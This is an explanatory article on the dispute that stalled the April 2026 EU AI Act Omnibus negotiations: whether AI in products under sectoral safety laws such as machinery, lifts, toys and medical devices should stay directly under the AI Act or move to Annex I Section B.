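# The dispute over sectoral exemptions that stalled the EU AI Act Omnibus talks in April 2026

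## Background: how the AI Act applies to products that have their own safety laws

On 28 April 2026, negotiators for the European Parliament and the Council of the EU, which represents the member states' governments, failed to reach a deal on changes to the AI Act after about twelve hours of talks. They had largely agreed to postpone the act's rules for high-risk AI. They disagreed on whether AI in products with their own safety laws, such as machinery, medical devices and toys, should stay subject to both those laws and the act or, as Parliament wanted, no longer be directly covered by the act.

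The AI Act, formally Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the EU's general law on artificial intelligence. It entered into force in August 2024 and applies in stages. Most of its requirements apply to high-risk AI systems, which companies may sell in the EU only if they meet rules on matters such as risk management, training data, documentation, record-keeping, human oversight and accuracy. A system can be high-risk in two ways. Annex III lists sensitive uses, such as recruitment and credit scoring, that do not depend on any product safety law. Annex I, the subject of the April 2026 dispute, lists EU safety laws for particular kinds of product, known as sectoral laws, and AI inside those products can also be high-risk.

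The overlap between the AI Act and the sectoral laws was deliberate. The EU had regulated machines and lifts for decades before it regulated AI. In its overview *AI Act*, the European Commission justifies the further law on the grounds that existing legislation offers some protection but does not deal with the particular problems of AI, such as the difficulty of finding out why a system made a decision. Much of the disagreement between the two sides was about whether that reason applies to a lift or a ventilator as well as to a hiring tool.

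### When AI in a product counts as high-risk

Plenty of AI in regulated products is not high-risk at all. Article 6(1) of the act sets two conditions, and both have to hold:

1. The AI system is a safety component of a product that an Annex I law covers, or is itself such a product.
2. That product needs a third-party conformity assessment under the Annex I law.

A conformity assessment is the procedure a manufacturer uses to show that a product meets the law. In a third-party assessment, a notified body examines the product or the manufacturer's quality system. Notified bodies are independent organisations that member states designate for this work.

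For the first condition, the definition in force in April 2026 treated a component as a safety component if it fulfilled a safety function, or if its failure or malfunctioning would endanger people's health and safety or property. The second test can cover AI that has no safety function. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), published for consultation three weeks after the April talks, illustrates this with household gas appliances. AI that tunes combustion to save energy is a safety component if its failure could lead to carbon monoxide, fire or an explosion. AI that schedules the heating around a family's habits is not one, since the worst outcome is discomfort or a higher bill. Software that times the closing of lift doors also qualifies, because a malfunction can injure someone, but a music recommender in a connected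 toy does not.

A maker therefore has considerable control over the first branch, because it states what the system is for, but much less over the second. In the recitals (the explanatory preamble) of the final amending law, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), the legislators conceded that the original definition lacked the clarity providers needed.

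Whether the second condition is met depends on the sectoral law. EU product laws draw on a common set of assessment procedures, called modules A to H. Under module A, the manufacturer checks its own product and takes responsibility for the result. Nearly all the other modules involve a notified body at the design stage, the production stage or both. Legislators choose the modules according to how risky and complex the product is. If a law assigns a product to module A without further conditions, AI in that product is not high-risk under Article 6(1), even if it performs a safety function.

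Some makers may use module A only if they follow harmonised standards, which are European technical standards. A product that follows them is presumed to meet the law. These makers might never deal with a notified body, but the European Commission still counts their products as meeting the second condition. It argues that the sectoral law has singled these products out for closer scrutiny, and that makers should not be able to choose their own risk class by choosing a procedure.

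That is a broad reading of "required", but a recital in the Toy Safety Regulation of 2025 supports it. The final version of the amending law also separates whether a product contains high-risk AI from whether a notified body must assess it. A product with high-risk AI can still be assessed using harmonised standards, without a notified body, where its sectoral law allows that. The broad reading matters to the dispute because it puts more products under two laws at once.

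### Section A and Section B

Once an AI system counts as high-risk, its maker's obligations depend on which section of Annex I lists the law covering the product. Section A lists laws that follow the New Legislative Framework, the EU's common template for product rules. Under that template, the law sets essential safety requirements, standards supply the technical detail, and the manufacturer demonstrates conformity and affixes the CE marking. The AI Act uses much the same template for high-risk systems, so its drafters could add its requirements to those of the Section A laws. Section B lists other product laws, several of which, including those on vehicles, require approval by a public authority.

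At the time of the April talks, Section A of Annex I contained twelve laws, covering machinery, toys, recreational craft, lifts, equipment for explosive atmospheres, radio equipment, pressure equipment, cableways, personal protective equipment, gas appliances, medical devices, and in vitro diagnostic devices (tests on samples such as blood). Section B contained eight, covering civil aviation security, two- and three-wheel vehicles, farm and forestry vehicles, marine equipment, the rail system, the approval of motor vehicles, the general safety of motor vehicles, and civil aviation as far as it concerns unmanned aircraft. Both lists are taken from artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Annex I*, which marks what changed in 2026.

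Cars and aircraft therefore already had the legal status that Parliament wanted to give other products. An account of the April talks that lists cars among the industries whose status was in dispute is wrong about the law.

Article 2(2) of the act limited which provisions applied to high-risk AI in Section B products. In the wording in force that April, which AGORA's *EU AI Act* (2024) reproduces, only Article 6(1), Articles 102 to 109 and Article 112 applied. Article 57, on regulatory sandboxes (test schemes supervised by an authority), could also apply once a sectoral law had incorporated the AI requirements. The rest of the act did not apply to these systems, including the requirements for high-risk AI in Articles 8 to 15, the duties of providers (those who supply AI systems) and deployers (those who use them professionally), the act's own conformity assessment rules, and the fines for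 breaches.

Little of the act still applied to products covered by the Section B laws. Article 6(1) attached the label "high-risk", and Article 112 provided for periodic reviews of the act. Articles 102 to 109 were the part that could have practical effect. They amended the eight Section B laws, one article for each, so that the Commission must take the AI Act's high-risk requirements into account when it makes detailed rules on AI safety components under those laws. For example, Article 103, reprinted in Hannes Snellman's *CHAPTER XIII*, adds this requirement to the regulation on farm vehicles. It applies there to delegated acts, which are binding rules that the Commission makes under a power given in a law and that Parliament or the Council can veto.

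A duty to take requirements into account is weaker than a duty to copy them, and these articles set no deadline. The European Commission uses lane assistance in cars as an example of AI whose malfunction could cause a collision, so it can be a safety component and, if the second condition also holds, high-risk. Yet its maker has no direct obligations under Articles 8 to 15 of the AI Act. The legislators meant this to be temporary, and a recital in the final amending law foresees that the Section B laws will "in due course" incorporate requirements corresponding to Articles 8 to 15. Whether a move from Section A to Section B looks like an exemption or a different way of imposing these requirements depends heavily on whether one expects the Commission to write good sectoral rules promptly.

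The AI Act's high-risk requirements apply directly to Section A products, alongside the sectoral law. Critics call this double regulation, although the act lets manufacturers build the AI checks into the risk management and quality systems they already run for the sectoral law.

### An example: a robot that stops when someone comes near

One example is a system that uses a camera and a trained model to detect whether a person is in a factory robot's work cell, and slows or stops the robot if so. The Commission's draft guidelines use almost exactly this case as their machinery example of a safety function, provided the purpose is to prevent injury. A system with that purpose meets the first condition of Article 6(1).

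To check the second condition, the maker has to look at machinery law. In April 2026, Annex I still listed the Machinery Directive of 2006. The Machinery Regulation, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), replaces that directive on 20 January 2027, and references to the directive then count as references to the regulation. On both the old and the new timetable, the AI Act's high-risk rules start applying to products after that date.

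The Machinery Regulation has its own list of riskier categories. Industrial robots as a category are not on it, so the maker of an ordinary one can assess it without a notified body. But the list does cover the vision system, because Part A includes machine-learning systems that ensure safety functions and whose behaviour is fully or partially "self-evolving", whether they are sold separately or built into a machine. The maker must use a notified body for these systems, though if the system is built in, the obligation doesn't extend to the rest of the robot. The second condition is therefore also met, and the vision system is high-risk.

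The classification is less certain if the model stops learning before it leaves the factory, because its maker could argue that a frozen model does not evolve. If sold as a separate device, it would still fall into Part B of the list, which covers protective devices that detect the presence of persons. Under Part B, the maker can avoid a notified body only by following harmonised standards (or equivalent specifications from the Commission) that cover all the relevant requirements, and on the Commission's reading the system remains high-risk. A frozen model that the robot's own manufacturer builds in is harder to classify, because the Machinery Regulation's definition of a safety component covers only parts that reach the market independently. The table below covers the simpler case of a partly self-evolving system built into the robot.

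| | Machinery law in Section A (the position in April 2026) | Machinery law in Section B (under the Article 2(2) rules of April 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Status of the vision system | High-risk | High-risk |
| Machinery Regulation | Applies in full | Applies in full |
| AI Act requirements on risk management, data, documentation, logs, human oversight and accuracy | The maker must meet them directly | The maker need not meet them unless machinery rules take them in |
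| Other AI Act duties of the maker, such as a quality management system | Apply | Do not apply |
| Conformity assessment | The machinery procedure, with a notified body, extended to the AI Act requirements | The machinery procedure, with a notified body, for machinery law alone |
| Declaration of conformity | One document that covers both laws | One document for machinery law |
| Start of the AI Act duties | 2 August 2027 (proposed: 2 August 2028) | No date |

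A robot in Section B (the second row of the table) would still be subject to rules about AI. The Machinery Regulation requires that a self-evolving control system keep the machine within its defined task and movement space, and that people can correct the machine at all times. The system must also be able to record data on its safety-related decisions, and those data must remain available for a year. Protective devices must stay fully effective or give a stop command. The manufacturer's risk assessment must cover hazards that could arise as the system's behaviour evolves in the ways its designers intended.

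Section A mostly adds duties about how the maker built the AI and how people supervise it. For example, under Section A the maker must answer directly for the quality of the training images, including whether they show people kneeling or half hidden behind a pallet. Under Section B the maker would still have to build a safe machine and might well check the same thing, but the AI Act's data rules would not require it to.

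A single assessment procedure for two laws works only if the notified body is competent in both. Oliver Belitz, a partner at the law firm Bird & Bird, wrote in Conventus Law after the April talks that the outcome of the dispute would determine, among other things, whether companies would face one assessment regime or two, and whether the bodies that already assess such products could also assess them against the AI Act.

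### The AI Omnibus and the people who negotiated it

The Commission proposed the AI Omnibus on 19 November 2025, as part of a wider package to simplify EU digital law, because preparations for the AI Act's high-risk rules were running late. The harmonised standards that companies were meant to use to comply were delayed, and so were the national arrangements for supervision and conformity assessment. As enacted in 2024, the high-risk rules were to apply from 2 August 2026 to Annex III systems and from 2 August 2027 to AI in Annex I products. The Commission proposed that they instead apply six or twelve months after it had confirmed that standards and guidance were available, with final dates by which they would apply in any case. Parliament and the Council both dropped the link to standards and, as Conventus Law records, turned the final dates into fixed start dates. The rules would apply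 from 2 December 2027 for Annex III, a delay of sixteen months, and from 2 August 2028 for Annex I, a delay of one year.

The AI Act's original deadlines applied until the amending law entered into force. The IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, noted in *EU AI Act reform talks stall as key compliance deadline looms* that slow negotiations could leave Annex III systems still bound by the August 2026 deadline. The delay therefore put pressure first on companies that sell products such as recruitment software. Makers of machines and medical devices, whose treatment was holding up the talks, had another year even under the original law.

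Parliament and the Council must adopt the same text before a proposal of this kind becomes law. They usually reach it through trilogues, which are closed negotiations between Parliament, the Council and the Commission. Parliament and the Council each negotiate from a mandate, the position they adopted beforehand, while the Commission defends its proposal and helps draft compromises. Officials prepare a document that sets the competing versions side by side, which in this case ran to about 170 pages, and leave the hardest points to the politicians. Any deal is provisional until Parliament and the Council formally approve it. By custom, no part of a deal is settled until all of it is, so the new dates could not go ahead while the question of products was open. The meeting of 28 April was the second political trilogue on the AI Omnibus.

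Cyprus, which held the Council's rotating presidency until the end of June 2026, negotiated for the member states under a mandate the Council had adopted on 13 March. Parliament's negotiators were Arba Kokalari, a Swedish member of the centre-right European People's Party group, and Michael McNamara, an Irish member of the liberal Renew group. They were co-rapporteurs, the members in charge of the file. Parliament had adopted their mandate on 26 March by 569 votes to 45. The services of Henna Virkkunen, the Finnish commissioner responsible for digital policy, handled the talks for the Commission. The two mandates matched on the dates, but Parliament wanted to move products towards their sectoral laws, while the Council would discuss only technical adjustments to the existing split.

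## The case for exempting products that have their own safety laws

Amendment 44 in Parliament's mandate of 26 March deleted Section A of Annex I and moved every law in it to Section B, so that the AI Act would no longer apply directly to AI in machinery, lifts, toys, medical devices or the other products those laws cover. Neither the Commission's proposal nor the Council's mandate contained this change. The amendment's wording is in the Parliament column of a late version of the negotiators' side-by-side document, *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026). It has thirteen entries for twelve laws because machinery appears twice, under the 2006 directive and under the regulation that replaces it.

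Parliament's proposal was only partly an exemption, though people usually call it one. On its own, Amendment 44 would have treated lift makers like carmakers, who already had no duties under Articles 8 to 15 until the Commission wrote them into sectoral rules. But Parliament paired it with twelve new articles, 110a to 110l, each of which amended one of the sectoral laws. Through these amendments, the AI Act's technical requirements would have applied as part of the sectoral laws.

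### How the requirements would have moved into sectoral law

The twelve articles follow one pattern. For machinery, Article 110a would have had these effects:

- The Commission could amend the essential health and safety requirements by delegated act, to keep up with technical progress or to deal with emerging risks.
- For high-risk AI, the "relevant requirements" of Articles 8 to 15 of the AI Act "shall be deemed to constitute essential health and safety requirements" of machinery law.
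- The Commission would have to take those requirements, and relevant harmonised standards, into account when it made delegated acts or common specifications (its own substitute for standards) for products with high-risk AI.
- For high-risk AI, the Commission could not go beyond what the AI Act requires.

The "deemed" clause matters most because, under Parliament's text, it would have made the AI requirements count as machinery requirements without further rule-making. Under the laws already in Section B, the Commission has to consider the AI requirements when it next makes detailed rules, and manufacturers don't have to meet them until the Commission has done so. The maker of the robot vision system described earlier would still have had to take responsibility for its training images, document the model, keep logs and provide for human oversight, but it would have done so under machinery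 law, and a machinery notified body would have checked the result.

| | Section B as it stood in April 2026 | Section B with Parliament's twelve articles |
|---|---|---|
| Requirements of Articles 8 to 15 | Reach makers only through detailed sectoral rules that the Commission has yet to write | The relevant ones count as essential requirements of the sectoral law |
| Commission's freedom to set stricter AI rules | No explicit limit | May not go beyond the AI Act for high-risk AI |
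| Conformity assessment | Sectoral procedure | Sectoral procedure, extended to the AI requirements |
| Other AI Act duties of the maker, such as a quality management system | Do not apply | Do not apply |
| AI Act fines | Do not apply | Do not apply |
| AI Act sandboxes | Open once the sectoral law has taken in the AI requirements | Arguably open from the start, since the "deemed" clause takes them in |

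Parliament explained the twelve articles in recital 23b. It wanted to "safeguard the horizontal nature" of the AI Act, that is, to keep it as one law for all sectors, and to keep the requirements consistent across sectoral laws. A connected toy, for example, can fall under both the toy rules and the radio equipment rules. If the Commission wrote separate AI requirements for each, the toy's maker could face two versions of the same duty. Parliament also wanted the Commission to consult authorities, notified bodies, civil society and industry before adopting any delegated act.

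Parliament described the change more loosely in public. Its press release after the committee vote, *MEPs support postponement of certain rules on artificial intelligence*, reports members' argument that AI Act obligations "can be less stringent" for products that sectoral laws already regulate, with the Commission updating those laws to close any gaps. The legal text keeps the technical requirements much the same, although the release would lead readers to expect lighter ones. The relief is mainly from the act's own quality management rules, assessment procedure and penalties.

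How much relief a maker got would also have depended on the word "relevant", which Parliament left undefined. A maker of pressure valves could reasonably argue that the AI Act's rules on bias in training data have little to do with its product. The same argument would be much weaker for a maker of person-detection systems, since a detector that often misses people in wheelchairs is both biased and dangerous. Until the Commission adopted delegated acts, makers, notified bodies and national authorities would have had to settle such questions case by case.

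The mandate also left a gap in the standards. A harmonised standard creates a presumption of conformity only with the law under which the Commission has cited it. Standards written for the AI Act would therefore not automatically have counted under machinery law, even though machinery law would have contained the AI Act's requirements. Makers of some protective devices can avoid assessment by a notified body only if harmonised standards cover all the relevant requirements, so they might have needed that assessment until new machinery standards appeared. The text the negotiators agreed in May lets machine makers rely on AI Act standards in the meantime.

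Other drafting problems suggest that Parliament's drafters fitted the change into a text built around the old split. They kept a list of codes for notified bodies in which twelve entries refer to points in Section A, although Section A would have been empty. They moved the old toy directive of 2009 to Section B but attached the new AI clause to the toy regulation of 2025. They set a start date for Articles 102 to 110 and none for Articles 110a to 110l. Parliament's alternative still needed work, though lawyers could have fixed these problems during the trilogues.

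### The argument against applying two laws to one product

Parliament argued in recital 23a that requirements may overlap when a sectoral law and the AI Act both apply. It said these overlaps could create legal uncertainty, raise compliance costs and put companies at a competitive disadvantage, "without providing additional benefits for the protection of health, safety or fundamental rights". Parliament therefore wanted the sectoral procedures and safety requirements to "remain the primary framework". It presented most of these claims as possibilities and gave no figures for them.

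The way engineers judge safety best illustrates the case for a single framework. Whether a robot cell is safe depends on the camera, the model, the speed of the arm and the brakes together. A model that misses a person in one frame out of a thousand may be harmless if the next frame arrives in time for the robot to stop, but lethal on a faster machine with a longer stopping distance. An error rate can therefore be judged only in relation to the rest of the machine, and the people best placed to do so are those who know the machine. On this view, a general AI law adds paperwork about one component, while the worker's safety still depends on the machinery assessment.

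Parliament followed this reasoning only partly. If product experts know best, they will sometimes conclude that a particular machine needs a stricter AI rule than the general law contains. The cap in Article 110a would have stopped the Commission from adopting one. This would have protected manufacturers against extra demands while ruling out some of the tailoring that makes sectoral rules attractive.

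A similar argument applies to the outside assessors. In a recital that Parliament left unchanged, the Commission explained that only bodies designated under the AI Act may carry out the act's conformity assessments, and only for the types of AI their designation covers. It proposed a system of codes to define those types. To examine the robot's vision system, a notified body would need the code for machinery and, it seems, another for AI that processes images and video. If the system kept learning in use, the body might also need the code for AI that learns from its environment. Without the right designation, even a body with long experience of protective devices could not carry out the assessment. National arrangements for conformity assessment were already late, so it was plausible to fear a shortage of designated bodies.

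The Commission responded by proposing to make designation easier, so that bodies seeking it under both laws would need only one application and one assessment. Amendment 7 in the joint committee report that the European Parliament (2026) issued on 19 March deletes the recital that explained this. The deletion is consistent with Amendment 44, because the single application was for bodies working under Section A laws and Parliament intended to leave no laws in that section. But designation under the AI Act is also when an authority checks that a body understands AI. Under Parliament's version, machinery bodies would have assessed compliance with the AI requirements without that check, unless sectoral law supplied one.

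Supporters also want a manufacturer to deal with one authority. In recital 3a, Parliament asked the Commission and national authorities to prevent "overlaps, inconsistent interpretations or divergent enforcement". This argument is weaker than it sounds, because the AI Act already makes the existing product authority the default supervisor for Section A products. Two authorities are likely to assess the same product differently only if a country has chosen to add a second one, or if the product falls under several sectoral laws.

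Arba Kokalari, the centre-right co-rapporteur, called for rules that "remove overlaps with sectoral legislation" and said Europe should "not punish companies who introduce innovative AI features in safe products". A lift maker, for example, can control its doors with a conventional light curtain and comply with lift law alone, or use a trained model that might detect a child's hand more reliably and comply with the AI Act as well. If the extra compliance costs enough, the maker will keep the older technology, and some passengers may be less safe as a result.

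That argument works where the existing assessment can still establish that the product is safe. Kokalari assumes that it can when she refers to "safe products". A lift that has passed its assessment with a light curtain is a safe product, but replacing the curtain with an AI model changes what made it safe. Her opponents doubt that a lift assessment would detect the ways an AI model can fail. Assessments under some sectoral laws may detect such failures better than others.

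Small manufacturers have perhaps the strongest claim to relief. Learning a second law, building a documentation system for it and paying an assessor are largely fixed costs for each type of product. A company that sells forty specialised machines a year has to recover them from forty sales, while a large competitor can spread them over thousands. Parliament noted in its mandate that 99.8% of EU companies are small or medium-sized, although it used the figure to justify extending the act's existing reliefs to slightly larger firms. The act requires a single set of technical documentation for a Section A product, so the complaint about keeping two files is not literally true, but a small firm would still have to spend time on the additional documentation.

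The Portuguese institute IPN described a similar gain for medical devices. According to its *EU "Digital Omnibus on AI"* (2026), AI built into a device would have been assessed mainly under the device regulations, instead of through a combined assessment under two laws. IPN also pointed out that some medical devices may be high-risk under Annex III, the list of sensitive uses. Under Parliament's change, a device that needs no notified body, and so falls outside Article 6(1), would still have been subject to the AI Act if its use was on that list, as the triage of emergency patients is.

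The manufacturers who would have saved the work had an obvious commercial interest in these arguments, but that doesn't make the arguments wrong, and manufacturers also know most about what the work involves. A more serious difficulty is that Parliament, in its own text, deemed the AI Act's requirements to be essential requirements of all twelve sectoral laws. It would not have needed to do this if the requirements brought no additional benefit, so it accepted, in effect, that the sectoral laws did not already fully contain them. It is easier to defend the narrower claim that manufacturers should meet the AI requirements through the procedures, assessors and authorities they already deal with.

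### How the demand entered Parliament's mandate

The two co-rapporteurs' draft report contained only the points they had been able to agree on, according to *MEPs present first amendments to text on revision of AI Act*, published by the Brussels news service Agence Europe. The shadow rapporteurs, who follow a file for the other political groups, then tabled their own amendments. By 11 March the negotiators were working from a set of compromise amendments and had nearly finished, according to Agence Europe's *MEPs finalise their negotiations on report revising AI Act*. The Council adopted its mandate on 13 March, before Parliament's committees had voted.

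The committees for the internal market and for civil liberties adopted the joint position on 18 March by 101 votes to 9, with 8 abstentions. The full Parliament followed on 26 March by a similarly wide margin, with 23 abstentions, according to the European Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2026). These majorities may overstate support for the exemptions, because members were voting on a package that also postponed the high-risk rules and banned "nudifier" systems, which generate sexual images of real people without their consent. A member who cared only about the ban, or only about the delay, had good reason to vote for the whole package.

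Kokalari's statement after the committee vote focused on removing overlaps. Her liberal co-rapporteur, Michael McNamara, did not mention sectoral laws in his. He welcomed a compromise that "at least the centrist parties" could accept and singled out the ban on nudifier apps as something citizens expected. The likeliest reading is that the centre-right pressed for the change to Annex I and other groups accepted it as part of a bargain. If so, support for emptying Section A was broad but may have been weak, which would matter once the Council rejected it.

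Parliament's own research service, EPRS (2026), warned that simplifying the EU's digital laws could upset the "fragile equilibrium" that negotiators reached when they first agreed on those laws.

### Germany's narrower proposal

Germany wanted a smaller change than Parliament did. It set out its position in a paper dated 23 October 2025, almost four weeks before the Commission made its proposal, and added written comments on 16 January 2026. Both dates come from the Council of the EU's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a working paper that collects 21 member states' comments on a draft of the Council's mandate. In late February, Germany still called its views preliminary.

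Germany made its proposal public on 30 April, two days after the talks failed. At an informal meeting of telecommunications ministers in Cyprus, Markus Richter, state secretary at the German digital ministry, recommended moving "industrial regulation" out of Section A and letting "the rest remain". Agence Europe's *AI omnibus* quotes him and reports that he wanted "a good compromise" between less bureaucracy and a clear legal framework. Seven other governments, including Spain's, opposed Parliament's version.

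"Industrial regulation" is not a category in Annex I, so the proposal left open which laws would move out of Section A. Machinery is clearly industrial, pressure equipment and equipment for explosive atmospheres probably are, and toys and recreational craft are not. Other laws are harder to classify. The radio equipment rules cover both phones and wireless sensors in refineries, and the lift rules cover equipment that industrial companies build and the general public uses. Medical devices come from a large manufacturing industry, but the people exposed to them are patients, and Richter's words are most naturally read as leaving them in Section A.

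The double regulation argument is stronger for the narrower version than for the full one. The Machinery Regulation already contains rules for self-evolving control systems, so the overlap that Parliament described in general terms is easier to find there than in laws written before machine learning was common. The harm that industrial machines cause is also mostly physical, which is the kind machinery law exists to prevent. Germany had its own interest too, since it has the largest machine-building industry in the EU.

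Parliament objected to applying two laws to any product that has its own safety law, but Germany's version gave up that general principle. Anyone who would leave toys and medical devices under both laws accepts that two laws are sometimes justified, and then has to show for each product why the second is not worth its cost. A split also creates a boundary that Parliament's version avoids. A factory robot with a built-in radio link can fall under the radio equipment rules as well as machinery law. If machinery moved to Section B and radio equipment stayed in Section A, the robot's maker might have to work out which law made its AI high-risk before knowing whether the AI Act's requirements applied directly.

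## The case for keeping products under the AI Act

The Council's mandate of 13 March left both lists in Annex I unchanged. It responded to complaints about overlap mainly by requiring the Commission to publish guidelines on Articles 8(2), 9(10) and 17(3). These existing provisions let manufacturers handle the AI requirements through the testing, risk management and quality systems they already run for the product. The Council's column is blank beside Parliament's recital on overlapping supervision in the negotiators' side-by-side document, *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council*.

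The Cypriot presidency explained the guidelines in the Council of the EU's *Revised mandate for negotiations with the European Parliament* (2026), a note of 17 April to the member states' ambassadors. It argued that companies could already combine the two sets of procedures but did not rely on this because they were unsure how it worked in practice. On this view, manufacturers need clearer instructions, and there is no reason to take their products out of the act.

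### What governments wrote before Parliament voted

The Council of the EU's *MS comments on the second Presidency compromise text* (2026) contains governments' written comments on a draft of the mandate, made by 26 February. A month later, Parliament adopted Amendment 44, which moved all of Section A to Section B. Article 2 was the obvious place to challenge the split between the two sections, because it limits which of the Act's rules apply to Section B products. Only Germany proposed changes to that article, and they concerned the exemption for scientific research.

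In its comments on Article 6, Finland raised the idea of emptying Section A, noting that Orgalim, an association of Europe's technology industries, had proposed it. Finland thought this could cut unnecessary administration while preserving essential safety requirements, but said that such a shift away from horizontal rules "requires discussion".

In written comments, Germany asked for a rule inside Section A that would give precedence to the more specific law (a lex specialis rule). Spain supported the idea on stricter terms. In April the presidency offered Parliament a third, even narrower version.

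| | Germany, February | Spain, February | Presidency, April |
|---|---|---|---|
| What could give way to sectoral law | High-risk requirements, duties of providers and deployers, and rules on monitoring, incident reporting and enforcement | High-risk requirements and duties of providers and deployers | Requirements in Articles 9 to 15 |
| Condition | Sectoral law has specific provisions "with the same objective", and the provider meets them | Sectoral law contains the requirements in at least the same detail | Sectoral law protects people at least as well, and overall protection does not fall |
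| When it takes effect | Automatically | Automatically | Once the Commission has adopted an implementing act naming the systems and requirements |

For example, the Machinery Regulation requires the robot vision system from the background section to record data on its safety-related decisions, and the AI Act has its own rules on logs. Under Germany's wording, the maker could argue that both rules have the same objective and follow only the machinery rule. Spain's wording would allow this only if the machinery rule was as detailed as the AI Act's. Under the presidency's wording, the maker would have to follow both rules until the Commission decided otherwise.

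Spain, which became one of the firmest opponents of Amendment 44, was therefore willing to let sectoral law take precedence if nothing was lost. It set a similar condition for cybersecurity, where other laws could replace the AI Act's rules if they were equally detailed and dealt specifically with AI systems rather than traditional software.

The comments on Article 43, which governs conformity assessment, were mostly practical:

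- Spain feared that the draft would apply all of Annex VII, the act's own assessment procedure, to Section A products, and it suggested narrower wording.
- Germany wanted to delete an 18-month deadline for existing notified bodies to apply for designation under the AI Act, and asked what would happen to bodies that came forward later.
- Ireland wanted the law to settle whether a radio product remains high-risk when its maker uses harmonised standards to avoid a notified body. Its communications regulator had warned that many makers take this route, so the answer affects how many products count as high-risk.
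- France asked for a reference to the new rules on using sensitive data to detect bias, so that harmonised standards could cover those rules too.

In its comments on how notified bodies are designated, Sweden pointed to long queues and a lack of competence under the medical device rules, and feared the same bottleneck for AI. It therefore shared the doubts of industry and Parliament about whether the assessment system for Section A would be ready.

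### The governments that opposed the change

Parliament's vote hardened positions. In the April note, the presidency told ambassadors that a meeting on 1 April and a round of written comments had shown "no support in the Council" for moving every law to Section B. Agence Europe named Spain, Denmark, Austria, the Netherlands, Slovenia, Slovakia and Hungary among the opponents. Óscar López, Spain's minister for digital transformation, made their political case at the ministers' meeting in Cyprus on 30 April, saying that "Spain is in favour of simplification, but not deregulation."

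The opposition was firm before the talks began. Agence Europe's *EU27 define ‘red lines’ for negotiations with European Parliament* describes a working document in which several countries strongly opposed merging the two sections. Luca Bertuzzi's *EU countries take position on AI Act changes ahead of crunch-time negotiation* (2026) reports that governments largely opposed putting AI rules into sectoral laws but were flexible about how the act classifies risk.

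The governments were more willing to reduce the number of products covered than to change which law covered them. In its April offer, the presidency proposed to narrow the definition of a safety component, so that AI that only assists users, improves performance or adds convenience would no longer count as fulfilling a safety function. Fewer products would then contain high-risk AI, but those that did would stay under the act.

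The presidency also asked the ambassadors whether they could accept moving some laws, such as the Machinery Regulation, if Parliament wanted more. According to Table.Media's *Industrial AI* (2026), published on 23 April, the member states rejected any weakening of the rules for industrial AI, knowing this would lead to open conflict with Parliament. Germany was in an awkward position because its chancellor, Friedrich Merz, had promised at the Hannover trade fair to free industrial AI from the "restrictive framework of AI regulation".

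### The Commission's position

The Commission did not back Parliament in the talks either. Ashley Casovan, in *Notes from the AI Governance Center*, wrote after the talks of 28 April that neither the Council nor the Commission supported the carve-out. (She also links the Council's reluctance to financial supervision, law enforcement and border management, but those areas are not in Annex I. They came up in a separate dispute over the powers of the Commission's AI Office.)

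Commissioner Henna Virkkunen avoided taking sides in public. On 5 May, the day before the next round of talks, she said she was "very confident" of a solution and that the negotiators needed "a good formulation and a good text", Agence Europe reported.

The Commission weakened its own position with a separate 2025 proposal on medical devices, which suggested moving the two device regulations from Section A to Section B. Finland supported this move in its February comments. *AI omnibus a necessary pause to enable real simplification* (2026), by the digital technology trade association DIGITALEUROPE, argues that the proposal "confirms what industry has long argued", that AI requirements for regulated products belong in sectoral frameworks. It also argues that the same logic should extend to comparable regimes.

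This is a good argument against the view that no product should ever leave Section A. It is less effective against moving laws case by case, when legislators are already revising them and can decide what their AI rules should be. Amendment 44, by contrast, would have moved twelve laws at once, through a bill meant mainly to change dates. The two positions are compatible on that reading, but a medical device maker could still fairly ask why the Commission thought the move right in one negotiation and did not support it in another.

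### One set of AI rules for every sector

The presidency's April note starts its case for a single law from the ways AI fails, which it lists as bias, unpredictable behaviour, poor accuracy or robustness, vulnerability to attack and lack of transparency. These problems come from the model and how its developers built it, and they can occur in a lift as easily as in a ventilator. If so, it makes sense to write the rules for them once and leave cables, brakes and sterile packaging to sectoral law.

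Suppliers also have a practical interest in a single AI law. A small company might sell the same person-detection software to makers of robots, lifts and cableways. Under one law, it could document its training data once for all its customers. If three sectoral laws contained different versions of the data rules, it would have to follow all three. As with small manufacturers, the extra work would be hardest for the smallest suppliers.

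Parliament answered that its twelve additional articles would have kept the requirements the same in every sectoral law. That meets much of the objection, but the same wording could still have been applied differently, because different authorities, notified bodies and standards committees would have decided which requirements were "relevant" to each product. The presidency predicted legal fragmentation, less legal certainty and inconsistencies between governance regimes.

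Supporters of the exemption can also point out that the AI Act has never applied a single set of rules to all products. Cars, aircraft and trains have been in Section B since 2024, so a supplier that also sells to carmakers already deals with more than one regime. The presidency's own offer would have allowed further differences by letting the Commission switch off particular requirements for particular products, but only where protection stayed at least as high. That condition is the main difference between the offer and Amendment 44.

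### Fundamental rights as well as safety

Product safety laws exist mainly to prevent injury and damage. The AI Act also protects fundamental rights, such as the right not to be discriminated against. For example, medical device software that estimates how urgently patients need treatment could perform well on average but regularly underrate the symptoms of one group. The AI Act requires the maker to look for such biases in its data and correct them, because they can harm health and amount to discrimination. A device maker might reply that a good clinical evaluation would reveal the problem anyway.

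The Next Web's *EU and Parliament fail to agree on AI Act changes* (2026) reports that more than 40 civil society groups wrote to Parliament in mid-April, arguing that the proposed changes weakened protection of fundamental rights, particularly for biometric identification, AI in schools and medical AI. The first two mostly fall under Annex III, which Amendment 44 did not touch, so the concern about medical AI bears most directly on the dispute over products. According to Casovan, the groups also warned that routing AI rules through sectoral laws could amount to deregulation.

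Consumer groups made a broader complaint. On 27 April, the day before the talks, the European consumer organisation BEUC published *Next steps AI Omnibus* (2026), which warns that weaker safeguards could erode consumers' trust in digital products and calls on the negotiators to preserve and strengthen existing protections. BEUC also disagreed with both Parliament and the Council, which wanted to delay the high-risk rules.

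Supporters of the exemption have a strong reply on machinery. A sensor that stops a press when a hand comes too close has little to do with most fundamental rights, and assessing them all would waste time. In February, Germany asked for an exception for rights that a system obviously does not affect. The presidency accepted the point in April and offered a clause under which makers need not identify risks that their system's intended purpose "manifestly" does not pose, using a safety component in machinery as its example. It thereby conceded that the rights argument is much weaker for some Section A products than for others. The argument is stronger for keeping medical devices and toys under the act than for keeping presses and pumps there, which is close to where Germany wanted to draw the line.

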